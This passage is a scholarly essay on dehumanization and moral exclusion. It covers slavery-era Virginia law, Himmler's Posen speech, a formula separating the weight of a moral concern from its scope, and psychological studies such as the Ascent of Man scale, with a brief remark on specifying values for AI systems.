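# Dehumanization and exclusion from moral concern, in human moralities and in AI values

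## What it means to give a group no moral weight

Dehumanization means perceiving or treating people as less than fully human. Moral exclusion means seeing some people as not covered by the rules of justice. The two often go together, and both are part of a common pattern in history, in which people who cared a good deal about justice, suffering or family acted as if these concerns did not extend to some groups. Psychologists study this pattern with surveys and experiments. Philosophers and religious writers have argued over it for much longer, and some have defended particular exclusions. More recently, the issue has arisen for artificial intelligence (AI), because people now have to decide what and whom AI systems should care about.

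One well-documented case comes from Virginia, where a convention in 1776 adopted a bill of rights whose first article declared all men "by nature equally free and independent". One delegate, Robert Carter Nicholas, opposed the wording as a pretext for civil upheaval. According to Edmund Randolph's *History of Virginia*, written around 1809, Nicholas was told that men asserting the general rights of man with arms in their hands ought not to be too particular about the limits of those rights, and that in any case slaves, "not being constituent members of our society", could never claim any benefit from the maxim. Randolph thought the answer somewhat inconsistent.

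Thirty years later, the courts had to decide what its first article meant. Holden Hudgins had long held Jackey Wright and her children as slaves. When he tried to sell some of them, she sued, arguing that her family was Native American and therefore free. George Wythe, the judge who first heard the case, ruled for her. According to Wythepedia's *Hudgins v. Wrights*, he took the article to mean that freedom is "the birth-right of every human being". The state's highest court also freed the Wrights but refused to extend his reasoning to Africans and their descendants. In *Hudgins v. Wright* (1806), edited by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, Judge St. George Tucker held that the article "was meant to embrace the case of free citizens, or aliens only". The court presumed that anyone who looked white or Native American was free, but required anyone who looked African to prove it.

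Such men seem to have cared about liberty, and Tucker, at least, saw the mismatch with slavery. He had earlier written a dissertation on slavery, now on Project Gutenberg, in which he described Americans offering vows "at the shrine of Liberty" while they imposed slavery on "our fellow men". Edmund Burke, in a 1775 speech that the University of Chicago Press reprints, argued that slaveholding made the attachment to liberty stronger. He said that where there are many slaves, the free are "by far the most proud and jealous of their freedom". Burke was generalizing from across an ocean and had a political case to make, but the colonists did go on to fight a war over liberty.

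### Concern, weight and scope

A *concern* is one thing that a morality cares about, such as suffering, fairness or liberty. Its *weight* is how much it counts against the other concerns of the same morality. Its *scope* is the set of beings to whom people apply it. The Virginians gave liberty a great weight and a narrow scope, and a simple formula keeps the two apart:

$$V = \sum_k a_k \sum_i s_k(i)\, u_k(i)$$

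Here $V$ is how good a state of affairs is according to the morality in question. The index $k$ ranges over the concerns, and $i$ over the beings whom the state of affairs affects. The weight of concern $k$ is $a_k$, and $u_k(i)$ is how well being $i$ fares on that concern. For liberty, $u_k(i)$ is positive if $i$ is free and negative if $i$ is captive. Coverage, $s_k(i)$, is the degree to which the morality applies concern $k$ to being $i$, with 1 for full coverage. The inner sum adds up how everyone fares on a single concern, weighting each being by its coverage. The outer sum combines these totals according to the weights of the concerns.

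Suppose liberty is the only concern, with a weight of 10, on a farm with two free people at +1 each and three enslaved people at −1 each. If liberty covers all five, $V$ is 10 × (2 − 3) = −10, and emancipation would raise it to 50. If coverage of the three is zero, $V$ is 10 × 2 = 20 both before and after emancipation. Raising the weight to 100 makes $V$ 200, but emancipation still does not change it. A higher weight can even count against emancipation. If the two free people feel the loss of their slaves as a slight infringement of their own liberty, and drop to 0.9 each, emancipation lowers $V$ by 2 at the lower weight and by 20 at the higher one. Tucker's worry that a broad reading would "overturn the rights of property" is roughly similar.

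Real moralities are not sums. A believer in rights may hold that no total of benefits justifies a murder, and fairness depends partly on how people stand in relation to one another, which a sum over individuals captures badly. But a believer in rights still has to say who has rights, and $s$ can record the answer.

A morality can go wrong in five ways that the formula keeps separate.

| Case | In the formula | Example |
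|---|---|---|
| Omitted concern | $a_k = 0$ | A man sees nothing wrong with reading private letters, whether a stranger's, his daughter's or his own. |
| Misweighted concern | $a_k$ too small or too large | A magistrate prizes order so far above liberty that he jails anyone for a rude pamphlet, his brother included. |
| Discounted group | $s_k(i)$ between 0 and 1 | A relief officer minds when foreigners go hungry, but would feed one compatriot before two of them. |
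| Excluded group | $s_k(i) = 0$ | A scrupulous shopkeeper cheats migrant labourers and never feels that a question of honesty has come up. |
| Hated group | $s_k(i)$ below 0 | A man in a feud pays to have his enemy's barn burnt, and is happier for it. |

The formula does not specify who ought to count or how much, so calling any of these an error requires a separate moral view. Nobody owes liberty to a stone, and most people excuse parents who put their own children first.

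Omission and exclusion are easy to confuse, because only the product of $a_k$ and $s_k(i)$ affects being $i$, and the product is zero in both. For example, the Roman statesman Cato the Elder, in his farming manual *De Agricultura*, told the landowner to sell off "the old and sick slaves" along with the worn-out oxen and the cull sheep. Plutarch, in his *Life of Cato the Elder*, took this as the mark of a mean nature that "recognizes no tie between man and man but that of necessity". He added that Cato had left even his war horse behind in Spain to save the city the cost of shipping it. Plutarch was in effect accusing Cato of an omitted concern, loyalty to those who had stopped being useful. But Cato's treatment of slaves and a horse is weak evidence that he lacked this concern altogether. We would also need to know how he treated others. If he stood by his free friends when they grew old,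 he had the concern, and his slaves fell outside it.

The difference between discounting a group's interests and excluding them matters even when the discount is very large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who says the racist gives "greater weight to the interests of members of his own race" when interests clash. That describes a discount, under which a large enough interest of an outsider still outweighs a member's smaller one. If coverage is 0.01, an injury to an outsider counts as much as an injury to a member that is a hundredth as bad, whereas if coverage is zero, an injury to an outsider doesn't count at all, however bad it is.

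Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, describe concern for others as a gradient that runs from wanting them harmed to caring about them more than about oneself, so $s$ can fall below 0 or exceed 1. *Zero weight* means that a being's interests make no difference to what someone judges right. *Negative weight* means that the being's suffering or loss itself counts as a gain. Someone who hates a group may therefore keep harming it even when he loses by it, whereas an indifferent person stops once he no longer benefits.

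This matters for AI because of *value specification*, which is deciding and stating, by rules, examples or training, what a system should care about. A system could learn from people that suffering is bad and liberty is good, and give each about the right weight, but also learn from them to apply both values to too few beings. It could still explain well why liberty matters, as most of the Virginia convention could have. Giving liberty more weight would not fix the problem, for the reason given in the farm example. Alignment researchers already disagree about how much is lost when a value system omits something people care about, and it is not obvious that excluding some beings from its concern is the same kind of fault.

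### Moral weight and usefulness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines an entity with moral status as one that matters morally "for its own sake", at least to some degree. *Moral Status*, a text from Cambridge, requires that people have obligations about how they treat the being, and that they have them for that being's sake. Both definitions leave out instrumental value, the value something has as a means to an end, as a tractor does.

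Slaveholders could take care to keep slaves alive and healthy because they were valuable property. Frederick Law Olmsted travelled through Virginia in the 1850s, and his account is available in the digital library Documenting the American South. One tobacco planter told him that he had hired an Irish gang to drain a wet stretch of land, though he believed his own slaves would have worked twice as fast. The work was dangerous, the planter said, and "a negro's life is too valuable to be risked at it". A slave's death would be "a considerable loss", whereas the Irishmen were free, so he would lose no property if they died. Another slaveholder said that skimping on food was a false economy and that it was in his interest to provide decent cabins and clothing, since people without them caught cold and could not work. He had once lost a "very valuable" man because the man had no shoes.

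In the formula, this kind of care enters only through the owner's own $u$, because the slave's health raises the owner's income. Good treatment is therefore weak evidence of moral weight, and bad treatment of a useful person may only show that the owner is a poor manager. A better test is whether the treatment changes when the person's usefulness changes but their interests do not, as Cato's treatment of his slaves did when they grew old.

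In his 1943 speech to SS generals at Posen, Heinrich Himmler gave Soviet lives no moral weight and valued them only for their usefulness to Germany. Soviet prisoners had died of hunger and exhaustion in 1941 by the tens and hundreds of thousands. He told his audience that this was no cause for regret in itself, and had become deplorable only now because Germany was short of labour. If ten thousand Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he said, that interested him only so far as the ditch got finished. He did call for honesty, decency, loyalty and comradeship, but said an SS man owed these to those of "our own blood and to nobody else".

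### One concern or all of them

Coverage has the subscript $k$ because a morality can exclude a group from one concern and include it in another. Plutarch observed that "kindness has a wider scope than justice," since people apply law and justice only to human beings, but a kind man also looks after his old dogs and horses. Similarly, young children cannot vote in any country, but hardly anyone concludes that their pain is unimportant.

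American slave law had a mixed pattern of this sort, at least on paper. *The Federalist 54* (1788), which James Madison probably wrote under the pen name Publius, presents a defence of it by an imagined Southerner. The law made the slave property in that he laboured for a master, could be sold, and had no protection for his liberty. But it also protected his life and limbs against violence and punished him for violence of his own, so the Southerner argued that it treated him as "a moral person". On that account, coverage was zero for liberty and above zero for life. The argument was self-interested, since it supported counting slaves towards the southern states' seats in Congress, and Publius himself called it "a little strained in some points".

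The Constitution counted each slave as three-fifths of a free inhabitant when apportioning House seats and direct taxes among the states. This fraction was not a moral coverage of 0.6, since a higher one would have given slaveholding states more power without doing anything for the slaves. Federalist No. 54, which defended the fraction, also noted that every state denied the vote to some inhabitants whom the census still counted. A group can have either political standing or moral weight without the other.

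### How close to zero

People rarely give a group literally no moral weight, and nobody can observe directly that they do. In North Carolina, a judge in *State v. Reed* (1823) challenged anyone to show him a law that put a slave's life "at the disposal of his master". Six years later, the state's supreme court decided *State v. Mann*. Murray recounts that John Mann had hired a slave named Lydia, whipped her for a minor offence, and shot and badly wounded her when she tried to get away. The authorities prosecuted Mann and a jury found against him, but the supreme court declared that slaves had no rights against their masters. The court's rule gave almost no weight to any harm to a slave short of death, while the jurors evidently thought that shooting Lydia was wrong. Similarly, Olmsted heard that a Virginia planter who underfed his slaves lost the respect of his neighbours.

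Even Himmler's Posen speech does not show that the men who heard it gave the victims no moral weight. He imagined an officer objecting that he could not make women and children dig a ditch because the work would kill them, and he called such an officer a murderer of his own blood. Himmler would not have needed to rebuke this objection if none of his listeners felt it.

People may also treat someone harshly because they believe the person deserves it. Social psychologists use *scope of justice* for the boundary that determines whether we judge others "by the same fairness rules" as ourselves, in the words of In-Mind's *Justice seems not to be for all*. Olson, Cheung and colleagues point out in *Social Justice Research* that researchers have used "moral exclusion" in two senses. In one, people believe that moral principles do not apply to the target at all. In the other, they withhold good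 treatment from someone and believe that morality justifies it, though outsiders disagree. The team's two experiments found evidence compatible with each. A judge who hangs a murderer because the crime deserves it is applying justice to him, so the hanging alone does not show that the judge places him outside the scope of justice.

Conduct can also mislead in the other direction. In a 1773 letter to Robert Pleasants, Patrick Henry called slavery "repugnant to humanity" and was amazed that it survived in a country "above all others fond of Liberty". He then admitted that he owned slaves he had bought himself, because of the "general inconvenience of living without them", and added: "I will not, I cannot justify it." Anthis and Paez distinguish the beliefs about who matters that people report from the beliefs their choices imply. Henry's letter suggests he gave slaves considerable moral weight,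 but his choices implied that he gave them very little, and it was his choices that affected the people he owned. Still, he differed from Himmler, because an argument about what he owed them could appeal to his stated belief that slavery was wrong.

"Effectively none" therefore needs a meaning that evidence can bear on. A reasonable reading is that a group's interests never change a decision when protecting them would appreciably disadvantage those who do count, however much the group stands to lose. Himmler also promised never to be "rough and heartless when it is not necessary". If he meant it, he gave the Russian women a moral weight slightly above zero, enough to break a tie but not enough to keep them from dying in the ditch. The relevant evidence is what people will give up for a group that is of no use to them, how they react when its members die, and whether they feel they owe anyone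 a reason.

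## Dehumanization and how it is measured

Psychologists have often studied the degree to which people see a group's members as human, assuming that this goes with how much moral weight they give the group. They have seldom asked about moral weight directly. How well this approach works depends partly on whether people see humanness as all-or-nothing. A person may discount a group's interests a little if they see its members as slightly less human, but may see no reason to count those interests if they think the members are not human at all.

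### What people deny

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025), early accounts often drew on atrocities such as the Holocaust and the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman argued in 1973 that seeing someone as fully human means granting them identity, which is being a distinct individual who makes choices, and community, which is belonging to a network of people who care about one another. A soldier who sees villagers only as members of an enemy group grants them neither. Kelman's account allows for degrees of dehumanization, since a person can seem more or less of an individual, but he was mainly concerned with killers who had excluded their victims from the human community altogether.

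Around 2000, the Belgian psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues began studying dehumanization in everyday life. People tend to think that animals share some emotions with us, such as fear and pleasure, and that others, such as guilt and nostalgia, are uniquely human. Leyens called the shared emotions primary and the uniquely human ones secondary. *Infrahumanization* is attributing fewer secondary emotions to an out-group than to one's own group, the in-group. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) cites findings of infrahumanization among French-speaking Belgians judging Flemish speakers, and among Spaniards and Canary Islanders judging each other. People attributed less bitterness as well as less compassion to the out-group, which suggested something other than dislike. However, *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup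 preference?* (Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues, 2025) notes that the "uniquely human" emotions in such studies tend to be the more prosocial ones. Infrahumanization is a matter of degree, and no one thinks French-speaking Belgians deny the Flemish all moral weight.

Nick Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006) distinguishes two senses of humanness. *Uniquely human* traits, such as rationality, civility and moral sensibility, separate people from animals, so denying them to a group likens it to animals. *Human nature* traits, such as warmth, emotional depth and openness, are central to being human even if animals share some of them, and denying them likens a group to objects or machines. Kteily and colleagues describe a study in which Anglo-Australians rated ethnic Chinese people lower than themselves on human nature traits but higher on uniquely human ones. In another study, Italians denied uniquely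 human traits to Haitians and human nature traits to Japanese people, and in each case those who denied more were less willing to help earthquake victims. Dehumanization in Haslam's model is also a matter of degree, since people can see a group as somewhat less warm or rational.

Other psychologists focus on the denial of mind. Heather Gray and colleagues found in 2007 that people judge minds by how much *agency* they have, the capacity to plan and pursue goals, and how much *experience*, the capacity to feel. Someone who applies his concern for suffering to everyone can still neglect people he believes feel little. Nineteenth-century defenders of slavery often claimed that slaves were relatively insensitive to pain, and a person who believed them might have given slaves' pain full coverage but underestimated how much they felt. In the formula, he would be wrong about $u_k(i)$ rather than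 setting $s_k(i)$ too low, and better evidence about pain might have changed his mind.

Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske used brain scans to look for signs that people deny others a mind. Fiske and others had proposed that people judge groups by warmth and competence, and Harris and Fiske expected people to dehumanize those they consider neither warm nor competent, such as homeless people and drug addicts. In 2006 they scanned 10 people as they looked at 48 photographs of members of various groups, and 12 others as they looked at pictures of objects. The medial prefrontal cortex, which is usually active when people think about other people, responded to every kind of group except the one low in both warmth and competence, and it did not respond to the objects. Harris and Fiske concluded that people do not process such groups primarily as human beings.

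The sample was very small, and weak activity in one brain area is poor evidence of what someone believes, because the area takes part in several kinds of thought. Harris and Fiske later raised activity in the area just by having participants judge which foods the people in the photographs would like. Participants may have given little thought to a homeless man until they had a reason to, which is different from believing that he has no mind.

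The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks psychologists have missed the worst cases. He says dehumanizers believe their victims have a subhuman essence that is inherited, permanent and all-or-nothing. He points out that Nazi ideologues considered Jews subhuman but also intelligent and highly competent, so they cannot have based that judgment on a lack of rationality or competence. Smith also argues that dehumanizers still respond to their victims' human faces, so they believe the victims are both human and subhuman and find them uncanny.

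Of these theories, Smith's leads most directly to zero weight, but it also needs the premise that subhuman creatures do not count. People can reject that premise, as Plutarch's kind man did when he looked after his old dogs. The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter's account does not need it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that dehumanizers may know full well that their victims are people who can suffer, but fail to see this as "a factor that counts against" mistreating them. This comes close to defining dehumanization as giving someone zero weight. It also means that a questionnaire about the emotions or traits people attribute to others could miss dehumanization completely.

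*A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people first detect whether something has a mind at all and then judge how much of a mind it has. On this account, dehumanization happens during the second step, so we can only dehumanize someone in whom we have already detected a possible mind. Among children aged three to six, only those with some ability to reason about other people's beliefs rated an out-group as less human, though children already liked out-groups less before they had that ability.

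The team also describes four experiments that recorded the brain's electrical activity while participants sorted faces into humans and avatars. Most of the faces were human, but a few were doll-like blends of 30% human face and 70% doll face. About 170 milliseconds after a face appeared, the brain already responded differently to humans and dolls, whichever group the faces belonged to. A later response, which is larger when a rare image stands out more, was smaller in nearly all the studies when the faces came from an out-group. The dolls apparently stood out less among out-group faces than among in-group ones.

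If Vaes and colleagues are right about the early response, participants detected a mind in everyone, which fits a discount better than exclusion. The later response is harder to interpret because people are worse at telling apart faces of other ethnicities, so unfamiliarity might explain some of the difference. The one experiment that found no group difference in this response marked the groups with a label at the start of each block. Vaes and colleagues think it found none because the label was less noticeable than the upside-down faces in the same experiment.

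### Subtle measures

Most measures of dehumanization are designed to hide their purpose from participants. To measure infrahumanization, researchers have one set of people rate how uniquely human various emotions are, then ask other people how well these emotions describe two groups. In one study, Kteily and colleagues had Americans use sliders from 0 to 100 to rate Americans and Arabs on six secondary emotions, such as hope and shame, and six primary ones, such as excitement and rage. They subtracted the Arab average for secondary emotions from the American one and found a gap of 8.9 points. For their main analyses they also adjusted for the gap in primary emotions, because someone who thinks Arabs are less emotional in general is not singling out the distinctively human emotions.

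Tests of Haslam's model use much the same method, but with traits such as "humble", "rude" and "curious" instead of emotions. The implicit association test measures how quickly participants sort names such as Omar and Bruce, and words such as "creature" and "citizen", by pressing one of two keys. The researcher compares sorting speed when Arab names share a key with animal words and when Arab names share a key with human words.

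These methods may measure several different attitudes, so a finding about one need not hold for the others. If they all measured the same attitude, people who dehumanize a group on one measure should tend to do so on the others. Vaes and colleagues write that ratings based on traits and ratings based on animal or machine images are often highly correlated. However, according to *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization*, a 2026 study of how children evaluate gender-nonconforming peers, correlations between measures range from null to moderate. In one study it cites, Americans openly rated obese people as less human but did not infrahumanize them.

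### The Ascent of Man scale

Kteily and colleagues wanted to measure *blatant dehumanization*, in which people openly rate a group as less evolved or less human. They showed participants the "Ascent of Man", five silhouettes that progress from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to a modern human. Participants then used a slider for each of several groups to indicate "how evolved you consider the average member of each group to be". The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 and subtracted the out-group's rating from the in-group's.

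In the first study, 172 Americans recruited online rated Americans 91.5 on average. They rated Europeans, the Japanese and five other nationalities about as high. They rated Chinese people 3.1 points lower than Americans, South Koreans 4.7 points lower, Mexican immigrants 7.9, Arabs 10.6 and Muslims 14.0. Participants read in the instructions that some people seem "no different than lower animals", which might have encouraged low ratings, but 96 other Americans who saw no instructions gave nearly the same ratings.

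The averages hide a good deal of disagreement. The average rating for Muslims was 77.6, but half of the participants rated them 91 or higher, and a quarter rated them 60 or lower. Averages also hide disagreement in most later samples, including the one in *The enemy as animal* (Bruneau and Kteily, 2017), which surveyed 521 Israelis during the 2014 war in Gaza.

| Who rated whom | Average gap | Median gap | A quarter of raters had a gap of at least |
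|---|---|---|---|
| Americans on Arabs, two samples in a calmer period | 10.6 and 9.4 | 0 and 0 | 20 and 12.8 |
| Americans on Arabs, after the Boston bombings | 15.6 | 0 | 25 |
| Britons on Muslims, after the Woolwich murder | 21.0 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| Hungarians on Roma | 29.0 | 20 | 50 |
| Americans on members of ISIS | 37.0 | 29 | 71.8 |
| Israelis on Palestinians, during the Gaza war | 39.8 | 40 | 69 |

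At least half of the Americans in each sample rated Arabs no lower than their own group, so the average gap came from a minority. Hungarians rating the Roma, and Israelis surveyed during the war, usually rated their own group considerably higher.

To test whether the slider added anything to the subtle measures, Kteily and colleagues used them together to predict people's attitudes. Among Americans rating Arabs, those with larger gaps on the slider wanted to give Arabs fewer visas, felt less anger and compassion when a shopkeeper and the police blamed an Arab teenager for a theft he had committed with a white friend, and were more likely to support torture and bombing. They also proposed less compensation for an innocent man the United States had held at Guantanamo for five years. The subtle measures predicted fewer of these attitudes, and usually less well. Several of the slider's associations,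 including those with visas and compensation, remained after the team took account of prejudice, which they measured in one study by how warmly participants felt towards each group.

The results were clearest in Hungary, where the team had a representative online sample of 906 people. Larger gaps in the ratings were associated with less money for integrating the Roma and more support for discriminating against them, even among people who disliked the Roma equally. The slider ratings were associated with both nearly three times as strongly as infrahumanization was. In the ISIS study, the team asked Americans to divide a grant between funding libraries and schools in Muslim communities in the United States and increasing surveillance and policing there. Those who rated members of ISIS as less evolved gave more to surveillance and policing. These findings are all correlations, so they do not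 establish that the ratings cause the attitudes.

The slider was also the most stable measure. When 57 of the participants who had rated Arabs did so again four months later, their two scores correlated at 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.46 for infrahumanization and about zero for uniquely human traits, so people's earlier scores on those traits did not predict their later ones.

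The team surveyed people about out-groups soon after two attacks in 2013. Americans surveyed 11 to 16 days after the Boston Marathon bombings of April 15 rated Arabs an average of 15.6 points below Americans. The gap was 10.8 points two months before the bombings and 10.1 points six months after. Infrahumanization did not rise significantly. Each survey used different people, and the gap widened mostly because ratings of Americans rose, not because ratings of Arabs fell. Still, participants who thought the bombings were probably Islamic terrorism did rate Arabs lower. Participants whose ratings showed a larger gap were also more likely to agree with a Twitter post that called for wiping out all Muslims, although average agreement was only 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

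On May 22, two British converts to Islam murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in Woolwich, London. Kteily and colleagues surveyed 128 non-Muslim Britons two to five days later and found an average gap of 21 points between their ratings of Britons and Muslims. People with larger gaps were more likely to support drone strikes and to think that the murder reflected on Islam as a whole. Kteily and colleagues write that ratings spiked after both attacks, but they had no British ratings from before the murder, so only the Boston data support a rise.

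A later systematic review of 96 studies from 2021 to 2025 found that people commonly dehumanize out-groups regardless of context, according to the University of Minnesota's *Jeffry Simpson on the Perpetration of Dehumanization*. It also found that people do this more if they are high in *social dominance orientation*, a preference for some groups to rank above others. Empathy and personal relationships between groups can reduce the tendency. The Ascent studies also linked dehumanization to social dominance. Across several samples, the slider correlated at 0.41 with the more aggressive side of this orientation, compared with 0.15 for infrahumanization. The first Ascent study fits less well with the finding that dehumanization is common regardless of context, since Americans rated seven of the twelve out-groups about as high as themselves. Kteily and colleagues had expected this, and suggested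 that subtle measures might suit friendly, high-status groups better.

### What a rating of 75 means

Someone who rates her own group 100 and another group 75 does not necessarily give the other group's interests three-quarters as much weight as her own group's. People who would put a chimpanzee at the bottom of the scale, which shows an ape-like ancestor, may still object to hurting it.

A person who gives a group a low rating may be describing its status or culture. The picture used for the ratings includes a spear, and Bruneau and Kteily asked how "evolved and civilized" each group was. When Americans rated members of ISIS, low ratings correlated most strongly with seeing them as immature, irrational and backward. One can see people this way and still care about their pain. Similarly, Vaes and colleagues point out that children would score low on traits such as being rational or educated,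 yet hardly anyone concludes that we dehumanize them. But status cannot be the whole explanation. Kteily and colleagues report that Palestinians in 2014 rated Israelis about 35 points below themselves, although Israel was much richer and had a far stronger army.

People may also give a low rating as an insult. Among the Israelis, the gap correlated at 0.47 with hatred, anger and hostility towards Palestinians, and people who are angry during a war may rate the other side low without believing it is less evolved. The pattern after Boston, when Americans mainly rated themselves higher, looks at least as much like solidarity as like a new belief about Arabs. However, a passing mood would not explain why people gave similar answers four months apart, or why the ratings still predicted attitudes after controlling for dislike.

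If a lower rating expresses less moral weight, people who give one should be willing to do less for the group. Kteily and colleagues had participants divide a 50-cent bonus between victims of the Boston bombings and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen. Participants with larger gaps between their ratings gave a smaller share to the drone victims, but the association was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for prejudice. In another study, participants could keep whatever they did not give to the drone victims. Those with larger gaps gave less, but the association was only marginally significant after a similar adjustment. In these tests, slider ratings predicted little about generosity towards Arabs beyond what ordinary dislike predicted.

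Bruneau and Kteily also asked the Israelis in their sample to imagine that a militant had wounded an Israeli soldier in a crowded part of Gaza, and that the soldier's comrades could save him only by firing a mortar shell. Participants then chose how many Palestinian civilian deaths would be acceptable, from 0 to 1,000. The median answer was 990, and half of them chose 1,000. On the slider, the same people gave Israelis an average of about 81 and Palestinians about 41. If those ratings measured moral weight, two Palestinian lives would count for roughly as much as one Israeli life, but most participants accepted far more than two Palestinian deaths to save one soldier.

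The two answers were only weakly correlated, at 0.26, so the slider accounted for about 7% of the variation in how many deaths people accepted, less than hostile emotions or conservatism did. The real connection may be stronger, because many people chose the maximum and their identical answers could hide differences between them. The number of deaths is also an imperfect measure of moral weight. Some participants may have thought that soldiers owe special loyalty to one another, or blamed the militants for fighting among civilians, and others may have picked the largest number out of defiance. Taken at face value, an answer of 1,000 means giving a Palestinian civilian at most a thousandth of the soldier's weight. Because 1,000 was the maximum, someone who gave Palestinians a very small weight would have chosen the same number as someone who gave them none.

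## Does seeing people as less than human explain harming them?

Many psychologists study dehumanization because they suspect that it makes violence easier. Their reasoning, often called the dehumanization hypothesis, runs roughly as follows:

1. Perpetrators see their victims as less than human.
2. People give little or no moral weight to whatever they see as less than human.
3. Perpetrators therefore lose the restraint that normally keeps people from harming one another.

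According to the dehumanization hypothesis, someone can keep an ordinary concern for suffering and still take part in a massacre, because he has come to see the victims as creatures that concern does not cover. The psychologist Harriet Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, argued that the hypothesis "does not withstand scrutiny". Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, replied that she had attacked "an unrecognizable straw man", since psychologists treat dehumanization as a matter of degree and do not claim that it always leads to harm. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, also thought most of her challenges were exaggerated, but conceded that two had merit.

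### What perpetrators believe about their victims

Propagandists often compare the people they want killed to rats, lice or snakes. Over points out that people compare themselves to animals too. Richard I of England was called the Lionheart, and American revolutionaries flew a flag with a rattlesnake on it, while Hutu propagandists in Rwanda used snakes to vilify the Tutsi. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues reply that a group can flatter itself with one animal and degrade its enemies with another, and that the word "animal" is rarely a compliment. That seems right, but as Over says, calling a group pandas would be odd and not very offensive. Much of the insult in "rats" must therefore come from their association with disease and filth, not from their being nonhuman.

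The same propaganda often accuses its targets of things that only people can do. In a 1939 tract, Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers and thieves. Over, following the philosopher Kate Manne, adds that nobody would keep reminding a rat that it is a rat, so the insult only makes sense if its target is human. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues object that if even calling people animals counts as evidence that the speaker sees them as human, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against that view. They and Vaes's team also point out that someone can see a group as less human in some respects and still grant it many human qualities.

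Smith (2025), in *Real Dehumanization*, answers similar objections from Manne and others with his view that dehumanizers see their victims as both human and subhuman. He explains that we perceive other people as human, but we also defer to experts, even when they contradict our senses. Smith believes physicists, for example, when they say that the solid-looking chair he is sitting on consists of tiny particles in empty space. If supposed experts announce that some group is not really human, people may believe them while still seeing its members as human.

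This creates a difficulty for Smith, because he also thinks that recognizing someone as human automatically triggers an inhibition against killing. Traldi (2021), in *The Dehumanization Debate*, a review of an earlier book of Smith's, objects that if dehumanizers never stop recognizing their victims as human, the inhibition should never switch off. Smith might reply that it sometimes lapses, since he describes dehumanizers as alternating between the two ways of seeing. But a theory on which perpetrators hold both views can accommodate almost anything they say about their victims. Over (2020) asks in her rejoinder, *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, what evidence would count against it. She notes that cartoon animals also mix the human and the nonhuman, and nobody finds them horrifying. She also proposes that researchers count both kinds of description in Nazi propaganda and Rwandan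 radio broadcasts, following a plan fixed in advance so that they cannot pick only the examples that suit them.

Laboratory evidence raises similar problems. In a 2008 study by Goff and colleagues, white participants implicitly associated Black Americans with apes, and those who had just seen ape-related words were more likely to condone police violence against a suspect, but only if he was Black. In reply, Over argues that associating two things is different from thinking them alike. A rat that has learned to associate a grey square with food does not try to eat the square. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues say that the association can still call up the judgment that a person is violent or mentally inferior, whether or not anybody believes the comparison. This is a good reason to worry about such associations, but as a defence of the hypothesis it gives up the first premise, at least as a claim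 about what people believe.

Over also doubts that people deny their victims a mind. Those who despise drug addicts, for example, tend to think they are greedy and lack self-control. For the same reason, she thinks Haslam's lists of human traits lean too heavily towards admirable ones. Spite and disloyalty are just as distinctive of humans, and she predicts that people would mention them if researchers asked how humans differ from angels rather than from animals. Vaes and colleagues reply that words like "spiteful" mostly express disapproval, so researchers could not use a questionnaire full of them to distinguish dehumanization from dislike. But a questionnaire full of admirable traits has the same defect. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues accept that if denying someone a trait does not also make people reluctant to count him as human, it would be simpler to say that they deny him the trait than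 to call it dehumanization.

### Whether being less than human puts anyone at risk

Even if perpetrators see their victims as less than human, that view does not have to lead to harm. Babies have no refinement and few complex beliefs, but their parents are devoted to them. Hitler adored his dogs, and in Britain the RSPCA, an animal charity, receives substantially more in donations than Shelter, the best-known charity for the homeless. Vaes and colleagues reply that the kind treatment of some animals does not make it safe for people to be likened to other animals, and that many people who say they love animals also eat them. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues concede more, accepting that Over's example of the baby casts doubt on whether a being needs human mental traits to receive the moral concern we give to humans, though they think belonging to the human category may still matter.

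Smith defines seeing people as less than human as seeing them as essentially having less intrinsic value than human beings have. This makes the missing second premise true by definition, but it makes the first much harder to establish, because rating a group low on refinement, or even on being "evolved", would no longer show that someone dehumanizes it in Smith's sense. Someone who does dehumanize people in this sense might also discount their interests without excluding them from moral concern.

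Over replies that seeing people as less than human is neither necessary nor sufficient for harming them. This is true, but it does not rule out a causal role, since smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer and still causes it. Her more serious objection is that the measures of dehumanization may be measuring ordinary dislike. In one well-known experiment, people said they would be more likely to answer an e-mail that began with the sender's disappointment than one that began with anger. The experimenters attributed this to people seeing disappointment as more distinctively human. Over suggests that a disappointed stranger just seems nicer than an angry one.

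### Separating dehumanization from dislike

The e-mail experiment was typical in this respect. Bunce and colleagues had 600 people rate 250 emotion words. One third rated how uniquely human each emotion was, one third rated how kind a person who often felt it would be, and one third rated how pleasant it was to feel. In 79.6% of the 152 infrahumanization studies the team then examined, and in 95.5% of those from the ten most cited papers, the uniquely human emotions were also the ones associated with kinder people. Participants who attributed more of these emotions to their own group may therefore have meant only that their group was nicer. The conclusion of a confounded study can still be true, though, and Bunce and colleagues did not set out to show that the theory is false.

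Studies that control for this problem have produced different results. In 2021, Florence Enock and colleagues ran seven experiments using sets of human and nonhuman traits matched for desirability. Participants attributed the desirable traits more to their own group and the undesirable ones more to the out-group, but overall they did not deny human traits to the out-group. In *Dehumanization after all*, Vaes used the same 60 traits in two preregistered studies of British people's views of immigrants, with 127 participants in each. For each participant, he calculated how closely the traits they thought typical of a group matched the traits they thought human, controlling for how positively they regarded each trait.

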